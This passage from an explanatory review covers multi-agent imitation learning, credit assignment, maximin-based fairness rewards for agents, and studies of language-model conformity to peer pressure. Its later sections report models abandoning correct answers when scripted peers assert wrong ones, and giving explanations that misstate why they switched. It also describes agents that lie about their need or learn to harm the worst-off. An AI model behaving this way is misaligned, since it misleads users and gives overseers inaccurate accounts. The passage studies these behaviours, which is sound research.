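The third step works because a sorting unrelated to ability mixes good and bad demonstrators in every cluster, so the clusters have similar average scores. Suppose eight anonymous cooks appear in four pairs, which score 6, 2, 2 and −2. Both cooks in the best pair keep plates ready, both in the worst pair block the passage, and the other two pairs have one of each. Sorting the cooks by this behavior gives an average pair score of 4 for those who keep plates ready and 0 for those who block the passage. If every pair has one cook who started on the left and one who started on the right, sorting by starting position gives both clusters an average of 2, so the learner should sort by behavior instead.

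Franzmeyer and colleagues show that their procedure is equivalent to clustering demonstrators by their hidden individual contributions if a group's score is the sum of those contributions. Clustering also significantly reduced the error in their estimates from anonymous data. But searching many possible clusterings for the largest differences can turn up differences due to chance, especially with few recordings, so a designer should check the chosen clusters on recordings left out of the search.

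### What the experiments found

Franzmeyer and colleagues tested the method in three domains. In the first, a simulated commons, agents draw on a shared resource that they can exhaust. The demonstrators followed fixed rules. The researchers ran one version with 12 demonstrators in groups of 3 and another with 120 in groups of 10. They used three desirability scores: the amount of the resource left at the end, the total the agents consumed, and the smallest amount any agent consumed.

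The second domain was Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare soup together. There were two kitchens, Cramped Room and Coordination Ring, and the score depended on the number of soups. In one set of recordings, 100 simulated cooks ranged evenly from near-optimal to deliberately obstructive. In another, three-quarters were near-optimal and the rest obstructive. A third set came from anonymous human players.

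The third was StarCraft, a combat game, with teams of three to six units. The researchers built a pool of 200 agents of differing ability and recorded 100 random teams out of about a billion possible ones. Each agent therefore appeared in only 1.5 to 3 recorded teams on average.

After training, every agent in the group used the same learned behaviour. The table compares copying everyone, copying everyone in high-scoring groups, and copying demonstrators with high Exchange Values. Higher numbers are better.

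| Test | Copy everyone | Filter by group score | Filter by Exchange Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commons, 12 agents, final pool | 2,694 | 5,324 | 10,577 |
| Commons, 12 agents, total consumed | 50.6 | 100.0 | 342.8 |
| Commons, 120 agents, final pool | 2,029 | 3,401 | 8,123 |
| Commons, 120 agents, total consumed | 38.9 | 77.1 | 270.0 |
| Commons, 120 agents, smallest consumption | 1.8 | 3.5 | 33.1 |
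| Cramped Room, varied cooks | 10.8 | 54.2 | 91.6 |
| Cramped Room, one-quarter obstructive | 40.8 | 64.8 | 104.2 |
| Cramped Room, humans | 153.3 | 163.3 | 170.9 |
| Coordination Ring, varied cooks | 15.4 | 24.0 | 30.2 |
| Coordination Ring, one-quarter obstructive | 10.4 | 14.6 | 12.4 |
| Coordination Ring, humans | 104.9 | 102.2 | 114.9 |
| StarCraft, 5 against 5 | 12.1 | 15.4 | 17.4 |
| StarCraft, 3 against 5 | 13.1 | 16.6 | 20.3 |
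| StarCraft, 6 against 8 | 8.6 | 9.1 | 10.0 |

The gains in the commons are very large. In the 12-agent version, the smallest individual consumption also rose, from 4.6 with the group filter to 44.2 with Exchange Values. The Exchange Value filter's relative advantage over the group filter was clearly larger in groups of ten only for the final pool, and about the same for the other two scores. This is surprising because the group filter should do worse as groups grow and bad members become harder to avoid. If a quarter of demonstrators are bad, 56% of random pairs contain none of them, compared with 6% of random groups of ten.

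The group filter did better in one test, Coordination Ring with obstructive cooks, where it scored 14.6 against 12.4. Neither method did well there, and the difference could easily be due to chance, since the standard deviation across the five training runs was about 2.5 for each method.

The researchers also tried offline reinforcement learning, which learns from the recordings by treating the group's score as a reward at the end. It scored between 6 and 26 in all the Overcooked tests, including those with human data, where copying everyone scored over 100. With only a single reward at the end of 400 steps, such a learner has very little information about which actions mattered.

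The human recordings are the most realistic test, and the improvements there were modest, about 10% over copying everyone. The lead over the group filter in Cramped Room (170.9 against 163.3) is too small to be convincing with five runs. Perhaps the human players had few habits worth avoiding, since copying all of them already worked well. The simulated demonstrators also suited the method better, because each kept the same rule or skill level throughout, as the method assumes.

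### When a contribution depends on the partners

In the four-demonstrator example, each demonstrator always adds the same amount, but this doesn't hold when people have to coordinate. Suppose three drivers keep left and one keeps right, and a pair scores 1 if it passes safely and 0 if it crashes. Each left-hand driver has an Exchange Value of 1/3, and the right-hand driver has −1. A threshold of zero therefore correctly selects the majority convention. The right-hand driver may be just as skilful as the others, but it gets a low value because it follows a different convention.

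If two drivers keep left and two keep right, all four have an Exchange Value of zero. The learner then copies nobody or, with a lower threshold, copies everybody and picks a side at random. Another rule is needed to break the tie, because filtering by group score keeps the successful pairs of both kinds.

Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Agents that Matter* that an agent's measured contribution to a team of language models also depends on the method of measurement. Measuring contributions by removing each agent assigns most of the credit or blame to agents that the team cannot run without, such as the one that assigns the work. Replacing the model behind an agent keeps its role filled, and in teams with such a coordinator this method spreads credit more widely. Replacement is the better test for a learner choosing whom to copy, because the learner will take over a place in a group.

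Removing one agent at a time can also miss useful agents. In an office-work test, two of the agents in Lu and colleagues' team had the same role, and adding the second brought no further gain. Removing any single agent from the full team made almost no difference, so most agents seemed unimportant. The Shapley value reflected their contributions because it also includes their effect on smaller teams, where no other agent could make up for their absence.

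### Who supplies the score

The method selects demonstrators that raise a given score, so a poorly chosen score will select bad demonstrators. For example, scoring a commons only by how much of the resource is left at the end will favour agents that take very little, whether or not they get enough to live on.

Using the smallest individual consumption as the desirability score measures fairness, since it applies the maximin principle. The choice of score can matter a lot in the windfall game, where two agents' demands must fit within 10 units. Suppose the recordings show every pairing of four demonstrators, two of whom always demand 5, while one demands 9 and one demands 1.

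| Demonstrator | Exchange Value, scored by total | Exchange Value, scored by smaller share |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the two that demand 5 | 0 | 4/3 |
| Demands 9 | −4 | −2 |
| Demands 1 | 4 | −2/3 |

When the score is the total and the threshold is zero, the learner copies only the demonstrator that demands 1. That demonstrator never causes a clash, so it improves the groups it joins. But if every agent then uses the learned behaviour, as in Franzmeyer and colleagues' experiments, each pair claims only 2 of the 10 units and wastes the rest. An Exchange Value measures how well a demonstrator fits into the existing mix of agents, which can differ from how well a group would do if every agent acted like that demonstrator. When the score is the smaller share, the learner copies the two demonstrators that demand 5, a behaviour that works when every agent adopts it.

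Agents can also rank differently under two reasonable scores. Lu and colleagues studied a team of language models acting as a panel of medical specialists, and replaced the model behind one agent at a time. The agents' ranking by contribution to diagnostic accuracy was almost the reverse of their ranking by contribution to ethical reasoning. Replacing the model behind the "Specialist" slightly lowered accuracy but raised the ethics score by 0.06, more than any other replacement. A learner that chose which agents to copy by their effect on accuracy would therefore tend to choose those with the worst effect on ethics.

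A language model may be able to score demonstrations when nobody else can. In *MisoDICE*, Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2025) had a model such as GPT-4o compare pairs of StarCraft recordings and pick the one that showed better play. Because the language model's judgements are error-prone in complex games, they trained a second program on these preferences to estimate the reward for each action. They then added up the rewards in each recording and treated the top-ranked recordings as expert play. The method ranks recordings of whole groups, so a weak player in a strong team still counts as an expert. It also relies on the language model's standard of good play, which the model may have learned from the kind of behaviour it is supposed to judge.

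Exchange Values can also do harm outside training. Franzmeyer and colleagues warn that people could misuse them to judge the individuals in the data, which could lead to unlawful discrimination. Such judgments can be wrong when there is little data, as in the example, where demonstrator A looked as bad as D with only two recordings.

### Judging actions instead of demonstrators

The method gives each demonstrator a single value and uses it to decide whether to copy everything that demonstrator did. This makes sense only if demonstrators behave consistently, an assumption Franzmeyer and colleagues leave to future work. A driver who adds 4 points per trip by day and subtracts 2 per trip by night, with equal numbers of each, adds 1 on average. If the other drivers add nothing, the learner will copy this driver's bad night driving along with its good day driving.

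*Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) treats each demonstrator as a mixture of good and bad behaviour. Its method estimates how often each demonstrator acts as an ideal agent would, and scores each action by how likely the ideal agent would be to take it in that situation. A learner could then keep the demonstrations of a driver who drives well by day and discard the same driver's poor night driving. These scores measure the quality of an action rather than its effect on a group, so they do not replace the Exchange Value when the group's outcome matters most.

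Xu, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Vision-Language-Action Models via Reinforced Fine Tuning*, combine the two ideas for teams of robots controlled by models that turn camera images and instructions into movements. A team loses 1 point for each step it takes and 100 points if it fails. A neural network predicts the team's final score before any robot acts, then again after including each robot's action in turn. Each robot's credit is the resulting change in the prediction. Suppose the prediction starts at −60, rises to −50 with the first robot's action and falls to −80 with the second's. The first robot's credit is +10 and the second's is −30, so training reinforces only the first robot's action, even if the team fails.

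The network processes the robots in an arbitrary order, which can affect who gets the blame. For example, one robot might let go of a cup just before the other has a firm grip. If the network processes the release first, it assumes that the other robot will behave as usual and catch the cup, so most of the blame falls on the catcher. If it processes the catcher first, more of the blame falls on the robot that let go.

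This stage of training raised the average success rate by 8.1 percentage points on eight simulated tasks and by 34 points on three tasks with real robot arms. Part of the improvement came from extra human demonstrations, which Xu and colleagues added for starting positions where the robots always failed. On four of the harder simulated tasks, success rose from 42.8% to 50.3% without these demonstrations and to 56.0% with them. The reported comparisons do not include a filter that keeps or drops whole team attempts, so they do not show how much individual credit adds.

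Researchers have applied the same approach to messages between language models. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) credits each agent in a team with the difference between the team's reward and the reward when that agent's part is masked out. *Collaborative Multi-Agent Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses credit to choose which remarks a team should learn from. Three GPT-5 specialists discussed 30 rare-disease cases, and the method turned the top quarter of their remarks into short written advice for later discussions.

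Hu and colleagues compared three ways of assigning the credit. Teams ranked the correct disease first in 40% of cases when credit was based on removing one agent's remark at a time, 39% when it was based on a simple quality rating of each remark, and 35% when it was based on approximate Shapley values. A comparison team that had no such advice also reached 35%. The correct disease was in the top ten about equally often with all three methods.

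The researchers found that Shapley values tended to favour remarks that helped the specialists agree, such as advice to integrate colleagues' comments coherently. Shapley values average a remark's effect over all the groupings, so a remark that helps a little in almost every grouping can outscore a decisive insight that helps a lot in only a few. This bias is serious for a learner that should resist bad influence, because such remarks would teach it to seek agreement even though they had not made the diagnosis more accurate. Hu and colleagues also warn that a growing store of advice can fill up with outdated or false rules.

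### Good behaviour until it matters

Even judging each action separately will miss harm that the score does not include. For example, a driver who neglects his brakes may have a perfect record at the junction, and the recording will not show any accident he causes a month later.

Rare harm is also easy to miss. Suppose a driver adds 1 point to the group's score on 99 trips out of 100 and subtracts 50 on the other. The driver adds 0.49 points on average, so if the other drivers add nothing, a threshold of zero lets the learner copy everything this driver did, including the dangerous trip. If the dangerous trip subtracted 200 points instead, the average would be −1.01 and the learner would reject the driver, but only if that trip were on record. A record of 50 trips has a 60% chance of including no dangerous ones.

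In that case the learner has no dangerous action to copy, but it has never seen this driver in the situation that matters, so the network must extrapolate from behaviour in ordinary traffic. The risk is greater for a learner that keeps copying the same demonstrators after they have qualified, because one of them may turn bad later, as the trusted peers did in Zhou and colleagues' tests.

The recordings can also mislead the learner if people are not assigned to groups at random. A hospital may give its hardest operations to its best surgeon, whose teams then have worse results than the others. The surgeon's Exchange Value would be too low because the cases were harder, and more recordings of the same kind would only make the learner more confident in the wrong answer. The designer would have to compare teams on operations of similar difficulty, or assign some cases at random.

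## Judging actions by their effect on the worst-off

Exchange Values help a designer choose demonstrators before training begins, for instance by how much each demonstrator raises the lowest consumption in a group. An agent already in a group can judge its own actions in a similar way. After each action, it checks whether the worst-off member has become better or worse off and includes the result in its reward.

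In *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents*, Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri (2025) built agents that judge actions by their effect on the worst-off. They named the agents RAWL·E after the philosopher John Rawls, who advanced maximin as a principle of fairness. They took the standard from moral philosophy because what a group ought to do cannot be inferred from its behaviour.

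### How a RAWL·E agent works

A RAWL·E agent has three modules:

- The ethics module compares the lowest well-being in the group before and after the agent acts. It then issues a self-directed sanction, which affects only the agent itself. Woodgate and colleagues liken a positive one to happiness from helping others and a negative one to guilt.
- The interaction module chooses actions by reinforcement learning. It adds the sanction to the reward from the environment and learns from the sum.
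- The norms module records the agent's behaviour as if-then rules, such as "if you have no berries, move".

If the sanction has size *ξ*, the agent gets +*ξ* when the lowest well-being rises, 0 when it stays the same and −*ξ* when it falls.

The norms module scores each rule by multiplying how often the agent has used it by the reward it brought, with a discount for age. When the record is full, it deletes the lowest-scoring rules. A behaviour counts as a norm once 90% of agents share it, which meant all four agents in the experiments.

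This module only keeps records and does not influence what the agent does next. The agents neither copy one another nor punish rule-breakers, so the "norms" are shared habits rather than rules that a group upholds. Maximin shapes them indirectly, by changing which actions each agent finds rewarding.

Suppose three agents have a well-being of 8, 6 and 2, and the first agent can choose between three actions:

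| Action | Well-being afterwards | Lowest | Total | Sanction in the equation | Sanction in the experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7, 6, 3 | 3 | 16 | +*ξ* | +0.4 |
| b | 12, 6, 2 | 2 | 20 | 0 | −0.4 |
| c | 12, 9, 1 | 1 | 22 | −*ξ* | −0.4 |

Maximin prefers a. An agent that maximised the total would choose c, although it halves the well-being of the worst-off agent.

The last two columns differ on b, which leaves the worst-off agent as it was. The equation gives b no sanction. But according to the description of the experiments, an agent loses 0.4 whenever it could have raised the minimum and did not, so b is penalised because a was available. The experimental rule therefore requires an agent to help the worst-off whenever it can, whereas the equation only requires it not to harm them. The paper's full list of rewards matches the equation rather than the experimental description,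 because it gives 0 for an action that doesn't change the minimum.

The sanction is large enough to change which action earns more reward. In the experiments, an ordinary agent earned 1.0 for picking a berry and 0.5 for throwing one to another agent. A RAWL·E agent earned 0.8 for picking a berry and 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 for a throw that raised the minimum. If it picked a berry when it could have made such a throw, its reward fell to 0.4.

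Woodgate and colleagues lowered the rewards for picking and eating so that RAWL·E agents would not gain an advantage just by earning more. But this also makes throwing relatively more attractive, even without the sanction, so maximin may not explain all of the results.

### Two berry harvests

The agents lived on a small grid with 12 berries, which they could pick, eat or throw to one another. Their health declined at every step, and eating restored some of it. An agent's well-being was the number of further steps it could survive on its health and the berries in its bag.

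In the "capabilities" harvest, tall agents could pick berries only from trees and short agents only from the ground. In the "allotment" harvest, each agent could pick only from its own plot, and some plots grew more berries than others. The researchers compared societies of four RAWL·E agents with societies of four ordinary agents, which also earned rewards for throwing berries but had no ethics module. Each society played 2,000 episodes of up to 50 steps. The table shows averages, with inequality given as a Gini index, where 0 is perfect equality.

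| Measure | Capabilities, ordinary | Capabilities, RAWL·E | Allotment, ordinary | Allotment, RAWL·E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inequality of well-being | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Lowest well-being | 5.81 | 7.69 | 7.18 | 10.82 |
| Total well-being | 35.25 | 37.05 | 51.50 | 59.80 |
| Fewest berries eaten by an agent | 3.62 | 3.98 | 3.79 | 4.50 |
| Total berries eaten | 16.52 | 16.96 | 18.94 | 20.60 |
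| Steps survived | 38.07 | 40.50 | 47.36 | 48.19 |

The worst-off agent's well-being was 32% higher with RAWL·E in the capabilities harvest and 51% higher in the allotments. Total well-being was also higher. The differences in berries eaten were not statistically significant, which suggests that much of the gain came from berries the agents were still carrying. The societies survived only slightly longer.

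The absolute numbers are hard to interpret. Woodgate and colleagues report that an agent starts with 5.0 health and loses 0.01 per step, so it should last 500 steps without eating. Yet many societies died out within 50 steps. Some setting must have differed from the published one, but this need not affect the comparison if both kinds of society had the same settings.

RAWL·E societies also developed more generous norms than ordinary societies. One was to throw a berry when the agent had high health and a medium number of berries and a neighbour had low well-being. In the capabilities harvest, RAWL·E societies developed the broader norm "if health is high, throw", while the ordinary societies' cooperative norms covered narrower circumstances. On average, RAWL·E agents used a cooperative norm 26.6 times in the capabilities harvest, compared with 14.6 for ordinary agents, and 41.9 times in the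 allotments, compared with 26.3.

These results show that agents that all start with a maximin incentive can develop fairer habits together, but not that such an agent would reject an unfair norm already in place. In the windfall game, for example, no agent can raise the lowest payoff by changing only its own demand, so departing from the 9/1 custom alone never earns a positive sanction. The 5/5 custom is better by the maximin standard, but an agent that judges one action at a time would keep following the 9/1 custom. A senior agent could raise the lowest payoff if it were able to give some of its winnings to the junior agent, as the berry-throwers could.

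### Fairness compared with total welfare

Ordinary agents are a weak comparison for maximin because they have no moral criterion. *Combining Normative Ethics Principles to Learn Prosocial Behaviour* (Woodgate and Ajmeri, 2025) compared maximin with two other principles. Utilitarian agents got a positive sanction when total well-being rose, and egalitarian agents got one when the agents' well-being moved closer to the average. A fourth kind of agent, PriENE, averaged the sanctions from all three principles.

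With sanctions of 1, 0 and −1, the earlier example comes out as follows:

| Action | Utilitarian | Maximin | Egalitarian | PriENE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a (7, 6, 3) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |
| b (12, 6, 2) | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| c (12, 9, 1) | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1/3 |

The researchers tested the agents in another berry harvest, in which each agent could collect only one colour and some colours were more plentiful. They ran 1,000 episodes of up to 200 steps. The table gives the average results, with selfish agents for comparison.

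| Society | Total berries | Fewest berries | Most berries | Inequality | Steps survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 69.12 | 2.06 | 35.48 | 0.43 | 95.08 |
| Utilitarian | 77.14 | 1.96 | 42.90 | 0.48 | 100.55 |
| Maximin | 79.51 | 2.09 | 37.95 | 0.42 | 106.20 |
| Egalitarian | 65.82 | 3.23 | 29.28 | 0.38 | 94.83 |
| PriENE | 78.64 | 2.81 | 35.00 | 0.37 | 106.85 |

Maximin hardly helped the worst-off agent, which ended with 2.09 berries, compared with 2.06 in the selfish society. But it produced the highest total, higher even than in the society whose agents were trying to raise the total. The egalitarian society did best for its worst-off member but had the lowest total. These averages are preliminary and were published without any measure of spread, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

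A society whose members all follow a principle will not necessarily do best by that principle. One likely reason is that the sanction depends only on the direction of a change, not its size. A maximin agent receives the same reward whether it raises the minimum by a tenth of a berry or by five berries, and it has no signal showing which small steps will leave the worst-off agent better off at the end.

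Utilitarian societies had the most inequality, and their worst-off members had even fewer berries than those in selfish societies. This supports a common objection to maximising the total, that it may make a minority worse off for everyone else's benefit.

### When only some agents hold a moral criterion

Woodgate and colleagues compared only societies whose four agents were all of the same kind, so they did not test a RAWL·E agent among selfish or hostile ones. Woodgate and Ajmeri leave mixed societies to future work.

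*Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2024) studied mixed populations that did not include a maximin agent. The agents repeatedly chose partners and played the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player either cooperates or defects. Two cooperators earn 3 points each, and two defectors earn 1 each. If only one player cooperates, the cooperator gets nothing and the defector gets 4. Agents could see what each potential partner had done last time.

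There were nine types of agent. Selfish agents learned from their own points, and four types had a moral reward instead:

- Utilitarian agents valued the pair's total points.
- Rule-following agents incurred a penalty for defecting against a partner who had cooperated last time.
- Equality agents valued equal payoffs.
- Kind agents earned a reward whenever they cooperated.

The other four were antisocial opposites of these, such as an agent that earned a reward for defecting. Each population had 16 agents, with eight of one type and one of each other type. The researchers ran each population 20 times for 30,000 episodes.

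Cooperation was highest when most agents were utilitarian or kind, at about 70% by the end. That is close to the share of agents with one of the four moral rewards in both populations (11 of 16, or 69%), so the majority does not seem to have led many of the others to cooperate. The selfish agent in the utilitarian population cooperated only about 10% of the time in the second half of training. Equality agents had more influence. They cooperated only about 40% of the time, because mutual defection is as equal as mutual cooperation, but the selfish agent among them learned to cooperate about as often.

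The rule-followers did worst. They learned to cooperate almost always, but they also learned to choose partners who had defected, because an agent cannot break a rule against betraying cooperators if it never meets one. Antisocial agents then exploited them repeatedly and earned especially high scores. The rule-followers satisfied their criterion while making the population worse, and the same can happen with any criterion that covers an agent's own conduct but not its choice of partners.

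Agents with moral rewards generally earned fewer points than selfish and antisocial ones. Each agent's type was fixed, so the moral agents could not abandon their criterion. If agents had instead copied whoever scored highest, the moral types would probably have become rarer.

Judging by the payoffs, a maximin agent would do whatever it expected its partner to do. If its partner cooperates, the lower of the two payoffs is 3 when the agent cooperates and 0 when it defects. If its partner defects, the lower payoff is 0 when the agent cooperates and 1 when it defects. This strategy protects the agent from exploitation but can trap it in mutual defection. A utilitarian agent would always cooperate, because that raises the pair's total from 4 to 6 if its partner cooperates and from 2 to 4 if its partner defects, so it gets 0 against a defector.

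*Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity* (2024) reports another asymmetry, in populations where agents have reputations. A defecting majority led a minority group to defect, but a defecting minority did not lead the majority to defect. Changing the norms agents used to judge members of their own group and outsiders could steer the population towards fair or unfair cooperation.

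### Knowing who is worst off

A RAWL·E agent observes the exact well-being of every other agent, which is rarely possible outside a simulation. Missing information is a particular problem for maximin. If the first agent in the example cannot observe the third, it will calculate the lowest well-being as 6 and will not detect that action c harms anyone. The worst-off may also be the hardest to observe, for example because they have no contact with the system that is supposed to help them.

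Agents that can't see all the others can make up for some of the missing information by sharing what they know. In *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026), each agent keeps an estimate of how well every other agent is doing. It updates its estimates of the agents it can see, and asks them for their estimates of the rest, adopting the most recent one for each. The paper reports that this worked as well as giving every agent full information. However, the tests used criteria that compare an agent with each of the others or with their average, and one outdated estimate distorts an average less than it distorts a minimum.

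Sharing estimates also lets agents lie. Suppose the second agent in the example, whose well-being is really 6, claims that it is 1. The reported figures are now 8, 1 and 2. Giving one unit to the liar raises the lowest reported figure from 1 to 2 and earns a positive sanction, while giving it to the agent that really is worst off leaves the lowest figure at 1 and earns nothing, so a single liar can divert all the help. Utilitarian agents would be less vulnerable, because understating one's well-being does not change how much a gift adds to the total.

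The agent could rely on facts that are hard to fake, such as how many berries another agent is carrying, or check claims before acting on them, as the platform did in Ye and Steinhardt's simulations. But neither method would identify an agent that really is badly off because it refuses to gather food and waits for others to throw it some. Woodgate and colleagues did not test their agents with others that lied or refused to gather food.

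### Large gains to everyone else

Maximin gives no weight to gains for anyone but the worst-off, however large. Suppose three agents start at 8, 6 and 2. One action raises the third agent to 2.1, while another raises the first to 80 and the second to 60 but leaves the third at 2. Maximin ranks the first action higher, which most people would find absurd.

Woodgate (2025), in *Ethical Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, accepts that every moral principle has some counter-intuitive implications, and sees combining principles as a way to balance their weaknesses. PriENE still has counter-intuitive implications, though. The small improvement raises the total, the minimum and equality, so it gets a combined sanction of 1. The huge gains raise the total but reduce equality and leave the minimum unchanged, so their combined sanction is 0.

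A designer who wants the size of a gain to count could score each outcome by its total plus *w* times its minimum. In the earlier example, action a then scores higher than both b and c if *w* is above 4. But the tiny improvement for the third agent outweighs the huge gains for the others only if *w* is above 1,259. With *w* at 10, the agent would protect the worst-off in the first case and accept the huge gains in the second.

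Choosing *w* is a moral judgement, and people disagree about it. Woodgate warns that building one moral doctrine into AI may impose it on people who do not share it. RAWL·E agents already make such a trade-off because they add the sanction to their ordinary reward, so they will learn to harm the worst-off agent if doing so earns enough extra reward. Woodgate and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest explicit safeguards against unethical outcomes.

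### Agents that cannot contribute equally

When agents differ in ability, their results are a poor guide to how cooperative they are. Demir and colleagues illustrate this with a Prisoner's Dilemma in which one prisoner has a previous conviction and so serves five extra years regardless of what either prisoner does. If he betrays a partner who stays silent, he serves five years and the partner serves three, so comparing their sentences would wrongly suggest that he was the one betrayed.

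Their remedy is to place each agent's result within its own range:

(result − worst result) / (best result − worst result)

The betrayer could have served between five and eight years, so he scores 1. His partner could have served between none and three, and scores 0. In longer games, the method uses the worst and best results the agent has had so far. Demir and colleagues also made agents with more influence over the environment care more about fairness.

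They tested these changes on two existing criteria. Inequity aversion penalises an agent for getting more or less than others, and social value orientation penalises it for straying from a target balance between its own rewards and the average of everyone else's. In one test, ten agents gathered apples, which grew back only if some nearby apples were left on the trees. Five agents earned 0.5 points per apple and the other five earned 1.5. Agents could zap one another out of the game for 25 steps.

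With ordinary inequity aversion, the low earners were penalized so heavily for falling behind that they stopped moving. With social value orientation, they singled out the high earners to zap, since this narrowed the gap. With the modified criteria, both groups gathered apples, and the low earners no longer targeted the high earners in particular.

Combining this correction with maximin would be risky, because the corrected scores measure the share of available berries an agent picks rather than how many it has. An agent whose plot grows only two berries may pick both and score 1, while a neighbour who picks six of a possible ten scores lower. If maximin used these scores, the agent with two berries would no longer count as the worst-off, although it has less to eat. A designer could use the corrected scores to judge who is cooperating and actual well-being to judge who needs help.

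## Measuring how readily an agent gives way to others

An agent with a sound criterion may still drop a correct answer because its peers disagree, or ignore its peers when they are right. Researchers measure both failings in language models in two rounds. The model first answers a question alone, then sees several peers' answers and answers again. Researchers usually write the peers' answers themselves, so they can control how many peers there are and whether their answers are correct.

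Let *t* be the correct answer, *a*₀ the model's first answer and *a*₁ its final one. The two main measures are:

harmful revision rate = P(*a*₁ ≠ *t* | *a*₀ = *t*)

beneficial revision rate = P(*a*₁ = *t* | *a*₀ ≠ *t*)

The harmful revision rate is the share of initially correct answers that the model gives up after seeing its peers' answers, and the beneficial revision rate is the share of initially wrong answers that it corrects. Suppose a model first gets 200 of 250 questions right, then gives up 70 of those correct answers and corrects 20 of the 50 wrong ones. Its harmful revision rate is 35% and its beneficial revision rate is 40%. Dividing by all 250 questions would give 28% and 8%, which would make the model seem much worse at accepting corrections than it is.

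Two benchmarks from 2025 use versions of this procedure. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) introduced BenchForm, which has 3,299 reasoning questions and six scripted peers. The peers are wrong from the start in one condition, right for several rounds and then wrong in a second, and wrong for several rounds and then right in a third. Five large models, including GPT-4o, lost an average of 23.5%, 31.3% and 47.2% of their correct answers in these conditions, respectively. Weng and colleagues call all three figures conformity rates. But the peers in the third condition end up giving the correct answer, so a model that gets it wrong is not matching them, and the last figure is closer to a measure of distrust.

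*LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure* (Song, Pala and colleagues, 2025) introduces KAIROS, a simulated quiz in which peers differ in how often they have agreed with the model in the past. When peers proposed a plausible wrong answer, Qwen2.5-14B kept 67.5% of its correct answers if those peers had always disagreed with it, but only 54.0% if they had always agreed. Song and colleagues also found that models lost more correct answers than they gained. However, each scripted peer had only a one-in-three chance of being right, so listening to them would lower most models' accuracy.

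### How much changes without a speaker

A model may change its answer simply because someone asks again, or because a wrong answer appears in its instructions. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, separated these effects from the influence of peers. They tested six small open models on seven sets of questions, asking each question in two rounds. Between the rounds they inserted six lines asserting the same answer, and varied only who seemed to be giving it.

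| Inserted text | Harmful revision, if the lines are wrong | Beneficial revision, if the lines are correct |
|---|---|---|
| Request to double-check (no answer asserted) | 10.3% | 7.6% |
| Six neutral reminders (no answer asserted) | 19.7% | 9.6% |
| "The answer is X", no speaker | 66.5% | 63.1% |
| The same, from numbered people | 57.4% | 55.5% |
| Chatty remarks from named peers | 66.8% | 63.4% |
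| The same, from a panel of expert professors | 79.4% | 78.4% |

Most of the change occurred even when the lines had no speaker. Attributing them to an expert panel raised the rate by 12.9 percentage points from the speaker-free level, while attributing them to numbered people lowered it by 9.1. The asserted answer had to be one of the listed options to have much effect, since asserting an unlisted one produced only 15.2% harmful revision. Hu and Qu suggest that models treat the repeated answer as evidence. In a separate test with two of the models, harmful revision was 98.9% when the lines were described as coming from "a retrieved reference" and 52.0% when they were described as an unrelated random string.

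The speaker-free condition can serve as a control. In the example above, 70 of the 200 correct answers, or 35%, flipped under peer pressure. Suppose 45 of them, or 22.5% of the 200, flip when the same wrong answer appears without a speaker. The peers then account for 12.5 of the 35 percentage points. If 20 answers flip when the researchers only ask the model to check its work, then 10 of the remaining 22.5 points come from instability and 12.5 from the asserted answer.

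These figures are uncertain because there were only 200 questions. If each condition had used a separate sample of 200, the 95% confidence interval for the peers' share would run from about 4 to 21 points. Hu and Qu used the same questions in both conditions, which usually narrows the interval.

Asking a model why it changed its answer is no substitute for a control. When Hu and Qu asked models to justify harmful revisions made without a speaker, the models gave reasons about the question itself in 95% of their explanations and acknowledged having reconsidered in only 1.4%.

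Subtracting the rate of answer changes without peers from the rate with peers gives a net effect, which can hide changes in both directions. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), five GPT-4o agents answered exam questions. Where they disagreed, each agent answered again twice, once after reconsidering alone and once after seeing the others' answers. Across 5,200 cases, agents changed their answers in 1,923 without peers and 2,436 with them, a difference of 9.9 percentage points. They changed their answers under both conditions in 1,342 cases, only with peers in 1,094, and only without peers in 581.

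Hao and colleagues count a change as conformity only if the agent kept its answer when alone and then switched to one that a peer had given. This happened in 960 (29.3%) of the 3,277 cases in which the agent had kept its answer when alone. This rate measures how often peers seem to change an otherwise stable answer, while the 9.9 points measure how much peers add to the overall rate of change. Even the stricter measure includes some random variation. On another set of questions, GPT-4o's answers to identical prompts differed in 22.4% of comparisons.

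### Misleading a model and correcting it

In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) compared harmful and beneficial revision in four small open models, using 2,500 questions and six scripted peers. In the baseline condition, three peers gave the correct answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. Harmful revision rose from 15.6% in the baseline to 62.9% when all six peers gave the same wrong answer. Beneficial revision rose less, from 32.7% to 51.5%, when all six gave the correct answer.

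Qu and colleagues suggest two reasons for the gap. The questions a model first gets wrong are probably harder, and the peers gave answers without explanations that might have helped.

The choice of baseline probably also explains much of the gap. A baseline group with three votes for the correct answer and one for each wrong answer already favours the correct one, which keeps harmful revision low and beneficial revision high. Hu and Qu used questions from the same pool, but their baseline was only a request to double-check. Relative to that baseline, unanimous numbered people raised harmful revision by 47.1 points and beneficial revision by 47.9, so the asymmetry disappears.

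It is too early to say that language models in general are easier to mislead than to correct, because Hao and colleagues found the reverse in GPT-4o. After adjusting for how many peers supported the agent's first answer, they found that agents corrected 33.1% of their wrong answers when at least one peer was right and gave up 24.4% of their correct ones.

Neither rate includes switches from one wrong answer to another. In Qu and colleagues' experiment, agents changed 56.8% of their initially wrong answers to the wrong answer that all six peers gave, compared with 20.7% that they changed to another wrong answer in the baseline. Switching to the peers' wrong answer does not change accuracy, but it leads agents that had made different errors to make the same one.

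### Conformity when no answer is correct

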